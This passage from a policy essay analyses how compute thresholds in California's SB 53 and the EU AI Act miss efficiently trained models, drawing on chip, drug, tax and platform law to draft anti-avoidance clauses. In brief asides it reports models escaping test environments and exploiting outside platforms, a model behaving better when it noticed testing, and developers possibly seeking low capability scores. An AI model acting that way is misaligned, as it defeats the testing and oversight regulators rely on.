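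Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release that accompanied the report, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The agency worked with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. It wants to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement.

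The release proposes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would make the 10^26 line irrelevant to those standards, so no developer could escape them by training more efficiently. It would also raise the question of what counts as an AI company, which SB 53 avoids. A travel website that fine-tunes an open model for customer service might count. The release also proposes independent oversight for "powerful AI models", but its main list of proposals contains no number or test for deciding which models are powerful, so the legislature would still have to write that definition.

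### Fewer models above 10^26 than forecast

Before 2026, people who studied the threshold were mostly worried that it would cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, based on trends in investment and in how developers divide their compute among models. The Center for Data Innovation, which gives Epoch AI's figure for 2027 as roughly 30, objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

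The Center for Data Innovation identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three such models by May 2026. That was well short of ten, with seven months left in the year.

Public counts are unreliable, however. CSIS found about eighteen models above 10^25 in May 2026, but about twenty already appeared to exceed that level at the end of 2024. A model's training compute cannot fall, so the two counts must have used different lists or different estimates. Counts may also omit a model if its developer keeps the compute total secret and outsiders have too little information to estimate it.

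There is probably a real shortfall as well. A forecast like Epoch AI's depends on how much of developers' growing compute goes into single large runs. If Kaplan is right, the leading developers can now get frontier models from smaller runs and spend the rest of their compute on experiments.

The threshold could still cover too many models, because companies behind the frontier can afford larger training runs every year. By Heim and Koessler's estimates, 10^26 operations would cost only about $10 million in 2030. Ordinary companies could then cross the threshold using methods the leaders had abandoned.

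### Why moving the line does not separate the two groups

Suppose company A trains a model using the newest methods and 8×10^25 operations. Company B uses 1.5×10^26 operations, but its older methods need three times as much compute for the same result. B would have needed 2.4×10^26 operations to match A's model, so B's model is weaker. SB 53 covers B's model but not A's.

The threshold is therefore both under-inclusive and over-inclusive here, and no other number would fix both errors. B's model used more operations than A's, so any threshold low enough to cover A's also covers B's. Raising the threshold to 2×10^26 would exempt B's model but still miss A's. To cover A's model without covering B's, the definition needs a second feature, such as measured capability.

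The threefold gap is realistic. Nesov guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 reduce the computation needed to build an equally capable model by about that factor. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations, which he only supposes, a developer using the newer methods could match it with 10^26. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the new model would fall just outside the law.

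Developers publish too few compute totals to show the same reversal with real models, but Kaplan shows it with pre-training loss, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. Its o3 model had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because reinforcement learning had added so much. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. In Anthropic's own figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

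Grok 3 will also remain a frontier model under SB 53 however old it gets. Some Claude models from 2026 do not count as frontier models, even though they were more capable than any model available when xAI released Grok 3.

Mistakenly covering Grok 3 burdens xAI very little, since SB 53 mainly requires documents and incident reports, but if the law leaves out a leading model, the state may learn nothing about it. With duties this light, it makes sense to err toward a low threshold. The balance would change if California attached mandatory outside testing to the same definition. The "compliance tax", as the Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion, would then be substantial for a company whose model was merely inefficient.

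### Efficiency or evasion

Nothing in Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it designed its models to avoid the law. A company that wants to evade a limit of 10^26 operations has a reason to use nearly all the compute allowed, perhaps 9.8×10^25, because using less makes the model weaker. McCandlish said that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26. A developer that trains a model with 3×10^25 operations uses less than a third of the compute it could use without becoming subject to SB 53, and the law gives it no reason to stay that far below the limit.

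Anthropic also volunteered the information, and it has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. Companies trying to avoid a definition don't usually campaign to widen it. Sacks has a less generous explanation, which is that a lower threshold could burden smaller developers and so favor better-funded laboratories. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposal carefully, and perhaps to want records supporting McCandlish's statement. But even if Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, it would have to comply with the lower threshold itself, and efficient training would still be the reason its models fell below the higher one.

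Compute thresholds can become obsolete quickly. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* concerns how fast the cost of matching an existing level of capability falls. In the discussion, estimates for three such levels imply that the cost falls 16- to 26-fold a year. If the compute required falls 16-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 6×10^24 a year from now, which is below even the EU's threshold. If it falls threefold a year, going from 10^26 to 10^25 would take a little over two years.

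The higher rates deserve some caution, partly because the estimates leave out proprietary models without good compute figures, although a participant in the discussion expects this to make progress look slower than it is. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. Still, even the threefold rate is fast compared with how long a statute stays in force.

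Once a developer knows which number the regulator uses, efficient training choices become harder to distinguish from evasion. Kaplan describes how this could happen with a limit on pre-training loss. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of training, by adding a second training objective, or by replacing next-word prediction with another method. None of these changes has to make the finished product worse, and customers don't buy a model for its loss figure, so the developer loses almost nothing by having a bad one. This can happen even if the developer doesn't set out to cheat, because its engineers may have several equally good ways to train a model, and the limit gives the company a reason to prefer the one with the worse loss.

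Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training alone would push laboratories towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and perhaps towards slipping ordinary next-word prediction into post-training. He offers some early evidence that models built this way would behave worse than those with larger base models. In Anthropic's automated tests, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, four models that went through post-training together scored, from smallest base model to largest, 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). He concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. SB 53 counts compute from both stages, so moving work from one to the other does not help a developer avoid its definition.

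The best-documented cases of companies designing products to fit a computing limit come from export controls on chips, where the limits took effect earlier and cost the sellers far more. If AI developers were evading the thresholds, evidence of it would be hard to find. A developer that decides it is outside SB 53 does not have to notify anyone or explain why, and neither does an EU provider whose own count stays below 10^25. A lack of formal claims would therefore be weak evidence of how many developers had privately made that calculation.

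### Looking for a cluster just below the line

Economists can detect avoidance without documents or confessions by using a bunching test. The test compares the number of firms just below a legal threshold with the number expected if the threshold did not exist. A surplus just below and a shortage just above suggest that some firms changed their behaviour, or their reporting, to stay under the threshold.

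Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen applied this reasoning to France in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but the French data from 1995 to 2007 had a bulge just below 50 employees and then a sharp drop. They estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly modest burden was enough to produce this pattern.

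The same test for AI would take four steps:

1. Collect the training compute of every large model.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the region around 10^26.
3. Use the curve to predict how many models should fall just below and just above the threshold.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual numbers.

There are far too few models to test for bunching below the threshold in this way, whereas France has thousands of firms near its threshold. Suppose that developers had no reason to avoid the threshold, and that CSIS's fifteen or so models between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same distance. On average, about 1.5 of them would fall between 8×10^25 and 10^26. Finding three or more there would look suspicious, but even with perfect measurements it would happen by chance about one time in six, and finding four or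 more about one time in twenty.

The measurements are also much too rough. Before McCandlish's statement, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 operations. Afterwards, he lowered his guess for the parameters used per token from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 3.0×10^26 operations with his old figures and 7.3×10^25 with the new ones. Changing two guesses moved a careful outsider's estimate from three times the threshold to below it.

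Estimates for other models are no more certain. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, which Nesov cites for his earlier figures, associates 1.3×10^27 operations with "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". He has since cut his guess for Anthropic's next large pre-training run from 6×10^27 to 1.5×10^27, although part of that change may be due to a different number format. If estimates are often wrong by a factor of four, models trained with 9×10^25 operations could have estimates anywhere from about 2×10^25 to 3.6×10^26. Errors of that size would hide a real cluster and could make one appear where none exists.

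A regulator with access to developers' records would have better estimates, but still not precise enough for a test of this kind. The EU accepts estimates within 30%, so a model declared at 9×10^25 might actually have taken 1.17×10^26. Models can also cluster for reasons other than gaming. Engineers like round numbers and may plan a run of 10^26 for that reason alone, and companies that buy the same chips at the same time and train for similar periods will end up with similar totals.

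With so few developers, the history of each run would be better evidence than the distribution of totals. If a company planned a run of 1.4×10^26 operations and stopped at 9.7×10^25 while the model was still improving quickly, an investigator could ask why. A fault in the data centre or a disappointing test result would be a good explanation. If the company then resumed the same work under another model's name, or moved it to a partner, the suspicion of gaming would be much stronger. This evidence would be in planning documents, chip schedules and training logs, which a developer could delete long before a regulator asked for them unless the law required it to keep them.

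## Writing an anti-avoidance clause, with lessons from drug, tax, chip and platform law

An anti-avoidance clause disregards arrangements made to escape a rule, or extends the rule to things equivalent to those it covers. California, New York and Illinois have no general anti-avoidance clause for frontier models, although New York and Illinois treat people acting in concert as one person. Regulators in other fields have had much more practice, and have tried several ways to stop chip and drug sellers, taxpayers and online platforms from staying just outside a legal definition.

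### Chips built to fit a limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips used to train AI. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

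Because the rule joined its two conditions with "and", Nvidia could avoid it by failing only one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company cut the A100's transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800, then sold a similar version of its newer H100 as the H800. The A800 could do arithmetic as fast as the A100. A slower link makes it harder for thousands of chips to train one model together, but engineers can partly compensate by organising the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

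A year later Commerce changed the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that certain uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test omits the transfer rate. A data-centre chip needs an ordinary licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

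| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| Half an A100 (imaginary) | 2,496 | 600 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Export Compliance Daily reports that officials expected the density threshold to capture the A800 and H800, but removing the transfer-rate criterion was enough to capture both, since they score above 4,800. The density threshold is useful because a company can't lower a ratio such as density by dividing the product. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half and sold twice as many chips, each would have scored only 2,496. But each chip's area would have halved too, so its density would still have been 6.0 and it would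 still have needed a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. The 2023 rule has a lower tier, for which exporters only have to notify the government, and it begins at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. The H20 scored just over 1% below that. Nvidia also restored the fast link, because the transfer rate no longer counted. But Nvidia had to give up much more performance to avoid this rule than the previous one. The H20 performs only about 15% as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100, whereas the A800 lost no arithmetic speed.

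The H20 is still good at running finished models, which depends more on fast memory than on arithmetic. In spring 2025 Commerce required Nvidia to get a licence for the H20 without redefining the test again, much as the European Commission can designate an AI model below 10^25 operations. By August it had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then moved the more powerful H200 to case-by-case review, and drafting can do little to prevent such policy changes.

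### Combining chips, and changing who buys them

The chip rules also add scores together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says manufacturers must calculate the score at the highest level of integration, up to a circuit board. Two chips that score 2,500 each therefore count as 5,000 if they share a board. Nobody has to prove why the manufacturer combined them. The rule also has a clear limit, because chips on separate boards are separate items.

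A broader clause in the 2022 rule extended some controls to products listed elsewhere that would "meet or exceed the performance parameters" of the restricted chips and computers. Exporters objected that the clause was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, because they would have to check products in every other category. In 2023 Commerce replaced it with specific entries in nine product categories. An equivalence clause in an AI statute would cause the same problem if every developer had to work out for itself which models were equivalent.

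Some buyers changed their ownership instead of the product. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on a US restricted list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. Commerce did not add Honor to the list, so Honor could again license American technology. Other Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Since 2023 the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and guidance from May 2026 confirmed that it applies wherever the buyer itself is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Commerce also wrote a rule extending the restricted list to affiliates of the companies on it, but suspended that rule for a year in November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

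A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. Commerce asked for comments on this in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, a January 2025 rule aimed to restrict such access, including through cloud services, but Commerce rescinded it that May. In November 2026, Commerce issued another rule. It requires a licence for chips intended for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Significant" is vague, whereas Commerce had used precise numbers to regulate the chips themselves for four years. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

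### Drugs defined by structure or by effect

A list of banned substances doesn't cover new ones, so British law also uses generic chemical definitions. These ban any compound that differs from a core structure only in specified ways, including compounds nobody has made yet. In April 2010 the government used one to ban the stimulant mephedrone and its relatives, defined by a core structure that included a single ring of carbon atoms. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, which has two fused rings in the same place, and the government had to ban it separately that July.

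The US Congress had tried a standard instead. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 sets out three conditions: a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most tightly controlled categories, a similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or a seller's claim or intention that the substance has such an effect. Although the Act joins these conditions with "or", in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the government accepted that it had to prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended.

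The Act treats an analogue as a banned drug only if it is intended for human consumption, so sellers had an obvious reason to label their products as not for consumption. Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, he often labelled them "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no analogue of certain listed drugs. But he had also compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, and the jury convicted him. A company that sells a general model as a "software engineering engine" would have a similar problem if its salespeople told customers the model could do anything.

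The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment because the jury instructions had not fully covered what McFadden had to know to be convicted. The government had to prove either that he knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the specific features that made it an analogue. It could prove this knowledge with circumstantial evidence, such as concealment or evasive behaviour.

Britain changed its approach with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which defines the substances it covers by their effect. They include anything that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. A chemist can't avoid the Act by altering a molecule unless the change also removes the effect that customers want. But the definition is so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, medicines and food. It was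 also unclear whether the definition covered "poppers". Before the Act took effect, the government's advisers concluded that it didn't, because poppers affect the brain only indirectly, and ministers agreed. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling the new drugs openly, though street dealers had taken over some of the trade.

A definition of frontier AI based on how developers train a model resembles a generic definition of a drug by chemical structure. A new training method can put a model outside it, as the second ring did for naphyrone. A definition based on capability resembles the 2016 Act, which defines substances by their effect. A capability definition is much harder to design around, but someone has to test each model and decide which harmless ones to exempt.

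### Tax schemes that follow the letter of the law

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she set up the Averill Corporation, had her company transfer the shares to it, dissolved it and took the shares herself. She then sold them and reported the profit as a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate. Averill existed for six days and did no other business. The transfer fitted the wording of the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation.

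In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled against her because the transfer had no business purpose and so was not the kind of reorganisation the statute covered. The Court therefore ignored Averill and treated what she received as an ordinary taxable dividend. Her motive alone did not settle the case, since the Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits.

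Courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress codified in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. Some courts had previously accepted either one alone. The penalty for failing the test is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction.

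A mechanical version of this test would also defeat transactions that Congress wanted to encourage. For example, a tax credit may lead a company to invest in a wind farm that loses money before tax. Most courts allow such credits even if the investment fails the test. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi argues that tests that ignore the tax statute at issue have caused inconsistency and confusion. He would treat them as presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut.

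The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 takes more account of the underlying law. It applies to an arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes, and if the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, given factors such as the principles behind the tax rules and whether it exploits a shortcoming in them. The tax authority has to prove its case and must first consult an independent panel. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme that used gold bullion to reward employees.

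### Services divided to stay below a user count

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. A company meets the Act's quantitative test if it is large enough and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company could try to stay below those user figures by splitting one service into several.

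Article 13, which Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* reproduces, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds. The ban covers contractual, commercial and technical methods and "any other means". If a company splits a service anyway, the European Commission can still designate the company as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand information as soon as it suspects a split, which is useful because the company usually holds the evidence of its purpose.

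The Commission can often decide what counts as one service instead of asking whether a company meant to evade the thresholds. In 2023 Apple argued that it ran five App Stores, one for each kind of device, and only the iPhone's met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one store because they all served the same purpose, so it did not need to accuse Apple of circumvention. In 2024 it also designated the iPad's operating system, which was below the thresholds, because it was an important gateway for businesses.

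The Act also lets companies openly dispute their status. According to the European Commission, Apple reported in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had met the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission then had 45 working days to decide whether the argument was strong enough to investigate. A company with a procedure like this has less need to redesign its product in secret.

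Article 13 does not end the problem, because a company that loses one argument can try another. *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) compares enforcing the anti-circumvention rules to the arcade game in which a new mole appears as soon as the player hits the last one.

### How a vague clause can keep the main rule simple

The legal scholar David Weisbach defended vague anti-abuse standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Rule writers usually design for common cases and accept mistakes in rare ones, where they do little harm. In tax, the rare cases become common because advisers look for unusual transactions that a rule treats too generously and sell them to as many clients as they can. If the law consists only of rules, the government has to write another provision to stop each such transaction, and advisers then look for mistakes in the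 new provision.

A general standard against abuse removes the need for most of these extra provisions. The main rule can stay short because it only has to produce the right result for ordinary transactions, and people with ordinary affairs rarely have to think about the standard. Without such a standard, the rules can grow as long as those in American tax law. Avi-Yonah, a law professor who wants Congress to adopt a general anti-abuse rule, says the tax code has more than a million words and the regulations add over four million.

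Weisbach's argument applies well to frontier AI. Developers could dispute almost every term in New York's original clause on distilled models. A legislature that tried to list every method would need further clauses on merged weights, resumed runs and cooperating models, and researchers would keep inventing new methods. A vague standard also takes less work to apply here than in tax, because only a few companies train models near the threshold.

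The main objection is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. In a brief supporting McFadden in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that federal courts used markedly different tests for whether a chemical structure was "similar", and that scientists had no agreed test. Two courts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same substance. The Supreme Court did not accept McFadden's vagueness argument. It noted that a knowledge requirement reduces the problem, since the government can't convict someone who knew neither that the substance was controlled nor what made it so. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, and SB 53's penalties are civil.

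Tax lawyers also answer that a vague standard becomes clearer as courts apply it. *Corporate Shams*, an article in the *New York University Law Review*, finds that more than a century of tax-abuse opinions collectively show where legal planning turns into abuse. But a new AI statute would have no such opinions, so the first company to lose a case would learn where the line was only from that ruling. With so few developers, courts might not issue many opinions for decades.

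A statute can make up for this by letting companies ask the regulator in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes how exporters of certain chips just below the main limit notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether they need a licence. An AI developer could similarly describe a planned training run and get a binding answer if it disclosed all the relevant facts. An independent panel like the British one could advise on difficult cases. The statute should also state its purpose, so that the regulator has a basis for deciding whether an arrangement defeats it.

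### Four clauses for an AI statute

Drug, tax, chip and platform law use four kinds of anti-avoidance clause. The sample clauses below would be added to a law like SB 53. In them, "the department" means whichever agency enforces the law.

A purpose clause depends on why someone made an arrangement:

> The department may treat a model or person as inside a definition in this chapter if it is reasonable to conclude that a main purpose of an arrangement was to keep that model or person outside it. Doing less training is not, by itself, such an arrangement.

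The phrase "reasonable to conclude" comes from the British tax rule and means the department does not have to prove what an executive was thinking. The second sentence follows the principle in *Gregory* that people may use what the law permits. Without that sentence, the department could pursue a company that cut a planned run from 1.05×10^26 operations to 0.99×10^26, and nobody could rely on the threshold. The sentence would not protect a company that stopped at 0.99×10^26 and continued the same training under another model's name, because that company would have done more than reduce its training.

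The clause also has to specify what happens once avoidance is found. In tax, a court can often ignore the artificial step and apply the law to what is left. If a regulator ignores the distillation that produced a model, nothing is left to count, because the model would not exist without it. The sample clause therefore lets the department treat the model as covered without inventing a compute total.

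A substance clause depends on what really happened, whatever the paperwork says:

> Contracts, company boundaries and product names do not determine who trained a model or how many operations its training took. Separate steps count as one training run by one person if they followed a single plan and separating them had no substantial effect other than its effect under this chapter.

An aggregation clause adds together things that someone has divided:

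> Persons who act together to train a model, or who are under common control, count as one person. Operations count towards one total if they trained the same weights, or trained models that a developer supplies to work together as a single product. These rules apply whatever the reason for dividing the work.

The last sentence follows the circuit-board rule for chips rather than Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, which requires an intention to circumvent. That sentence lets the department count the eight-model assistant described earlier as one product with 1.6×10^26 operations. The words "a single product" limit what can be added together; without a limit, the department could add up every model a company had ever trained.

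An equivalence clause covers models that can do the same things as those the law is aimed at:

> The department may designate a foundation model, whatever its training compute, if the department's published tests show that it matches the most capable foundation models in any area of catastrophic risk. Anyone who trained a designated model becomes a frontier developer of that model 30 days after the department notifies them.

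This is a fuller version of the capability alternative recommended earlier. It applies regardless of architecture or training method, because a requirement of similar structure, like the Analogue Act's, would let unfamiliar designs escape. It compares a model with the best foundation models rather than with "frontier models", because Grok 3 will always be a frontier model under SB 53, and ordinary models may match it in a few years.

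### Three cases

In the first case, two unrelated companies agree to train one model, each performing 6×10^25 operations on the same weights, and both keep the trained model. In the second, a company uses 3×10^25 operations to train a student model on outputs from another company's frontier model, and the student becomes as good as the best models at finding security flaws. In the third, a company with better training methods uses 4×10^25 operations to match the best models in every respect, without having considered the statute.

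| Clause | Shared training run | Distilled model | Efficient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only with evidence of purpose | Only with evidence of purpose | No |
| Substance | Probably not | No | No |
| Aggregation | Yes | No | No |
| Equivalence | Only if the model is capable enough | Yes, once someone tests it | Yes, once someone tests it |

The substance clause does poorly on the shared run because the two companies are real. Each pays half the cost and uses its own chips, so dividing the run has a substantial effect apart from its legal one. If one of them were a shell company like Averill, set up for the project and dissolved afterwards, the clause would apply. The aggregation clause covers both cases because it requires only that the companies acted together. It treats them as one person that used 1.2×10^26 operations.

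Distillation is hard to catch with a purpose clause because it saves so much money. At about $70 million per 10^26 operations, training the student costs $21 million, while training an equally good model from scratch would cost $210 million if it took 3×10^26 operations. The $189 million saving is enough to explain the company's choice, so a court would want to see e-mails about the threshold before finding that the company meant to avoid it. The substance clause fails too, because the teacher has its own developer and customers. It would work against a company that trained a large teacher only to produce one student and then deleted the teacher, since both steps would be part of a single plan.

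The purpose, substance and aggregation clauses all fail to cover the efficient model. The company did not arrange anything to escape the law, its operation count is accurate, and it has no partner or second model whose operations could be added. A regulator could stretch the purpose clause to cover the model only by treating good engineering as suspicious, and the company could then object very strongly that it had no fair notice. A legislature that added only these three clauses would probably still have missed the Claude models below 10^26 operations that McCandlish described.

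The equivalence clause works because it is a second differentia, which a model can meet without meeting the first, so it applies whether or not the developer was trying to avoid the law. Its weakness is that someone has to test the model. The department could require developers to run its published tests on every foundation model above 10^25 operations and report the results. A company could then no longer stay outside the law by not testing its model. But a developer could still try to get a low score, so the department would also need the power to run the tests itself.

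An efficient developer has done nothing wrong, so designation should not penalize it for anything it did beforehand. The 30 days' notice gives it time to write a transparency report and set up incident reporting. The purpose clause can be harsher. If two executives agree in writing to move half a training run to a partner so that neither company has to report, they already know the facts that make the arrangement avoidance, and the law could fairly apply to them from the day they started.

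I would enact the aggregation and equivalence clauses first, because neither depends on motive and together they cover all three cases. I would add the purpose clause to cover methods nobody has thought of yet, provided developers can ask for a ruling in advance. The substance clause adds the least, because the aggregation clause already covers shell companies and subsidiaries, but it would still help against a teacher model trained for a single student model.

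## Keeping the definition current

An equivalence clause can bring an efficient model under the law, but only after an agency has tested it. If the main threshold is so outdated that most leading models fall below it, the agency will have to test and designate nearly all of them one by one. Someone therefore needs the power to change the threshold, and perhaps to replace compute with another test if no compute threshold identifies the right models any more.

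### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, the threshold would have to fall to 5×10^25 in October 2024, 2.5×10^25 in October 2025 and 1.25×10^25 in October 2026 to cover the same capability. If it stays at 10^26 throughout, a developer in October 2026 can stay just below it with a model that would have taken nearly 8×10^26 operations to build in October 2023.

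The real rate is probably faster. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over three years, that is 4.5 halvings, so the threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 23. That estimate is old and leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. The more recent estimates of the fall in the LessWrong discussion mentioned earlier range from 16- to 26-fold a year.

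| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Threshold in October 2026 for the same capability | Time until a fixed threshold is wrong by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25×10^25 | 12 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 4.4×10^24 | 8 months |
| Sixteenfold | 2.4×10^22 | 3 months |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, because a model too small to meet the EU's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model could then match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2023. The sixteenfold rate comes from developers catching up with capabilities that others had already reached, and it may not last. But even at the rate in the middle row, a regulator would have only eight months before the threshold was off by a factor of two.

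A frontier law may not need to hold capability constant. A threshold of 4.4×10^24 would be just above the rough total for Thomson Reuters' legal model, so a slightly faster rate of decline would have made a legal publisher's research tool a frontier model. That is the right result if the law targets a fixed danger that society has not yet learned to handle. If the law targets the leading models of the day, the threshold should follow the compute that leading developers use. That compute has changed much less, because larger budgets have offset better methods. The top models of 2024 took up to about 5×10^25 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would still serve that purpose. The statute has to specify whether the regulator should tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability or to the leading models, or any change to the number will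 be open to the objection that it serves the wrong purpose.

### The European Commission's power

The EU's legislators gave the European Commission the power to update the definition. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. A delegated act changes a non-essential part of an EU law without new legislation. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, and can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capability, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

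The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The Act's text, as consolidated on July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

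Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, which is an argument for raising the threshold. McCandlish's disclosure in December is an argument against doing so, because if the Commission had moved to 10^26 to exempt the less capable models, it would also have removed the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026.

An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than in California, because the Commission can designate a model below it and the provider of a model above it can contest the model's status. Article 51(3) is weak because it sets no timetable. The Commission decides when a change is "necessary", and nobody has to explain publicly why it hasn't made one.

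### California's yearly recommendation

Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the three frontier definitions. Only the legislature can change them. Ordinary California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally become law in January 2028 at the earliest. If compute needs halve every eight months, a threshold that was right when the department proposed it would be almost three times too high by then.

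The California Department of Technology had apparently not published its first report by early December. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing in August 2026. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it would review only public comments that arrived before June 1, 2026. Anthropic's proposal for a threshold of 10^25 and McCandlish's figures both came later, but the department can still consider them because the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence". It will also have its parent agency's November report, which recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's announcement.

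The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in October 2025 that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models below the 10^26 threshold. It described the yearly report as the law's response, but the gains came before the first report was due.

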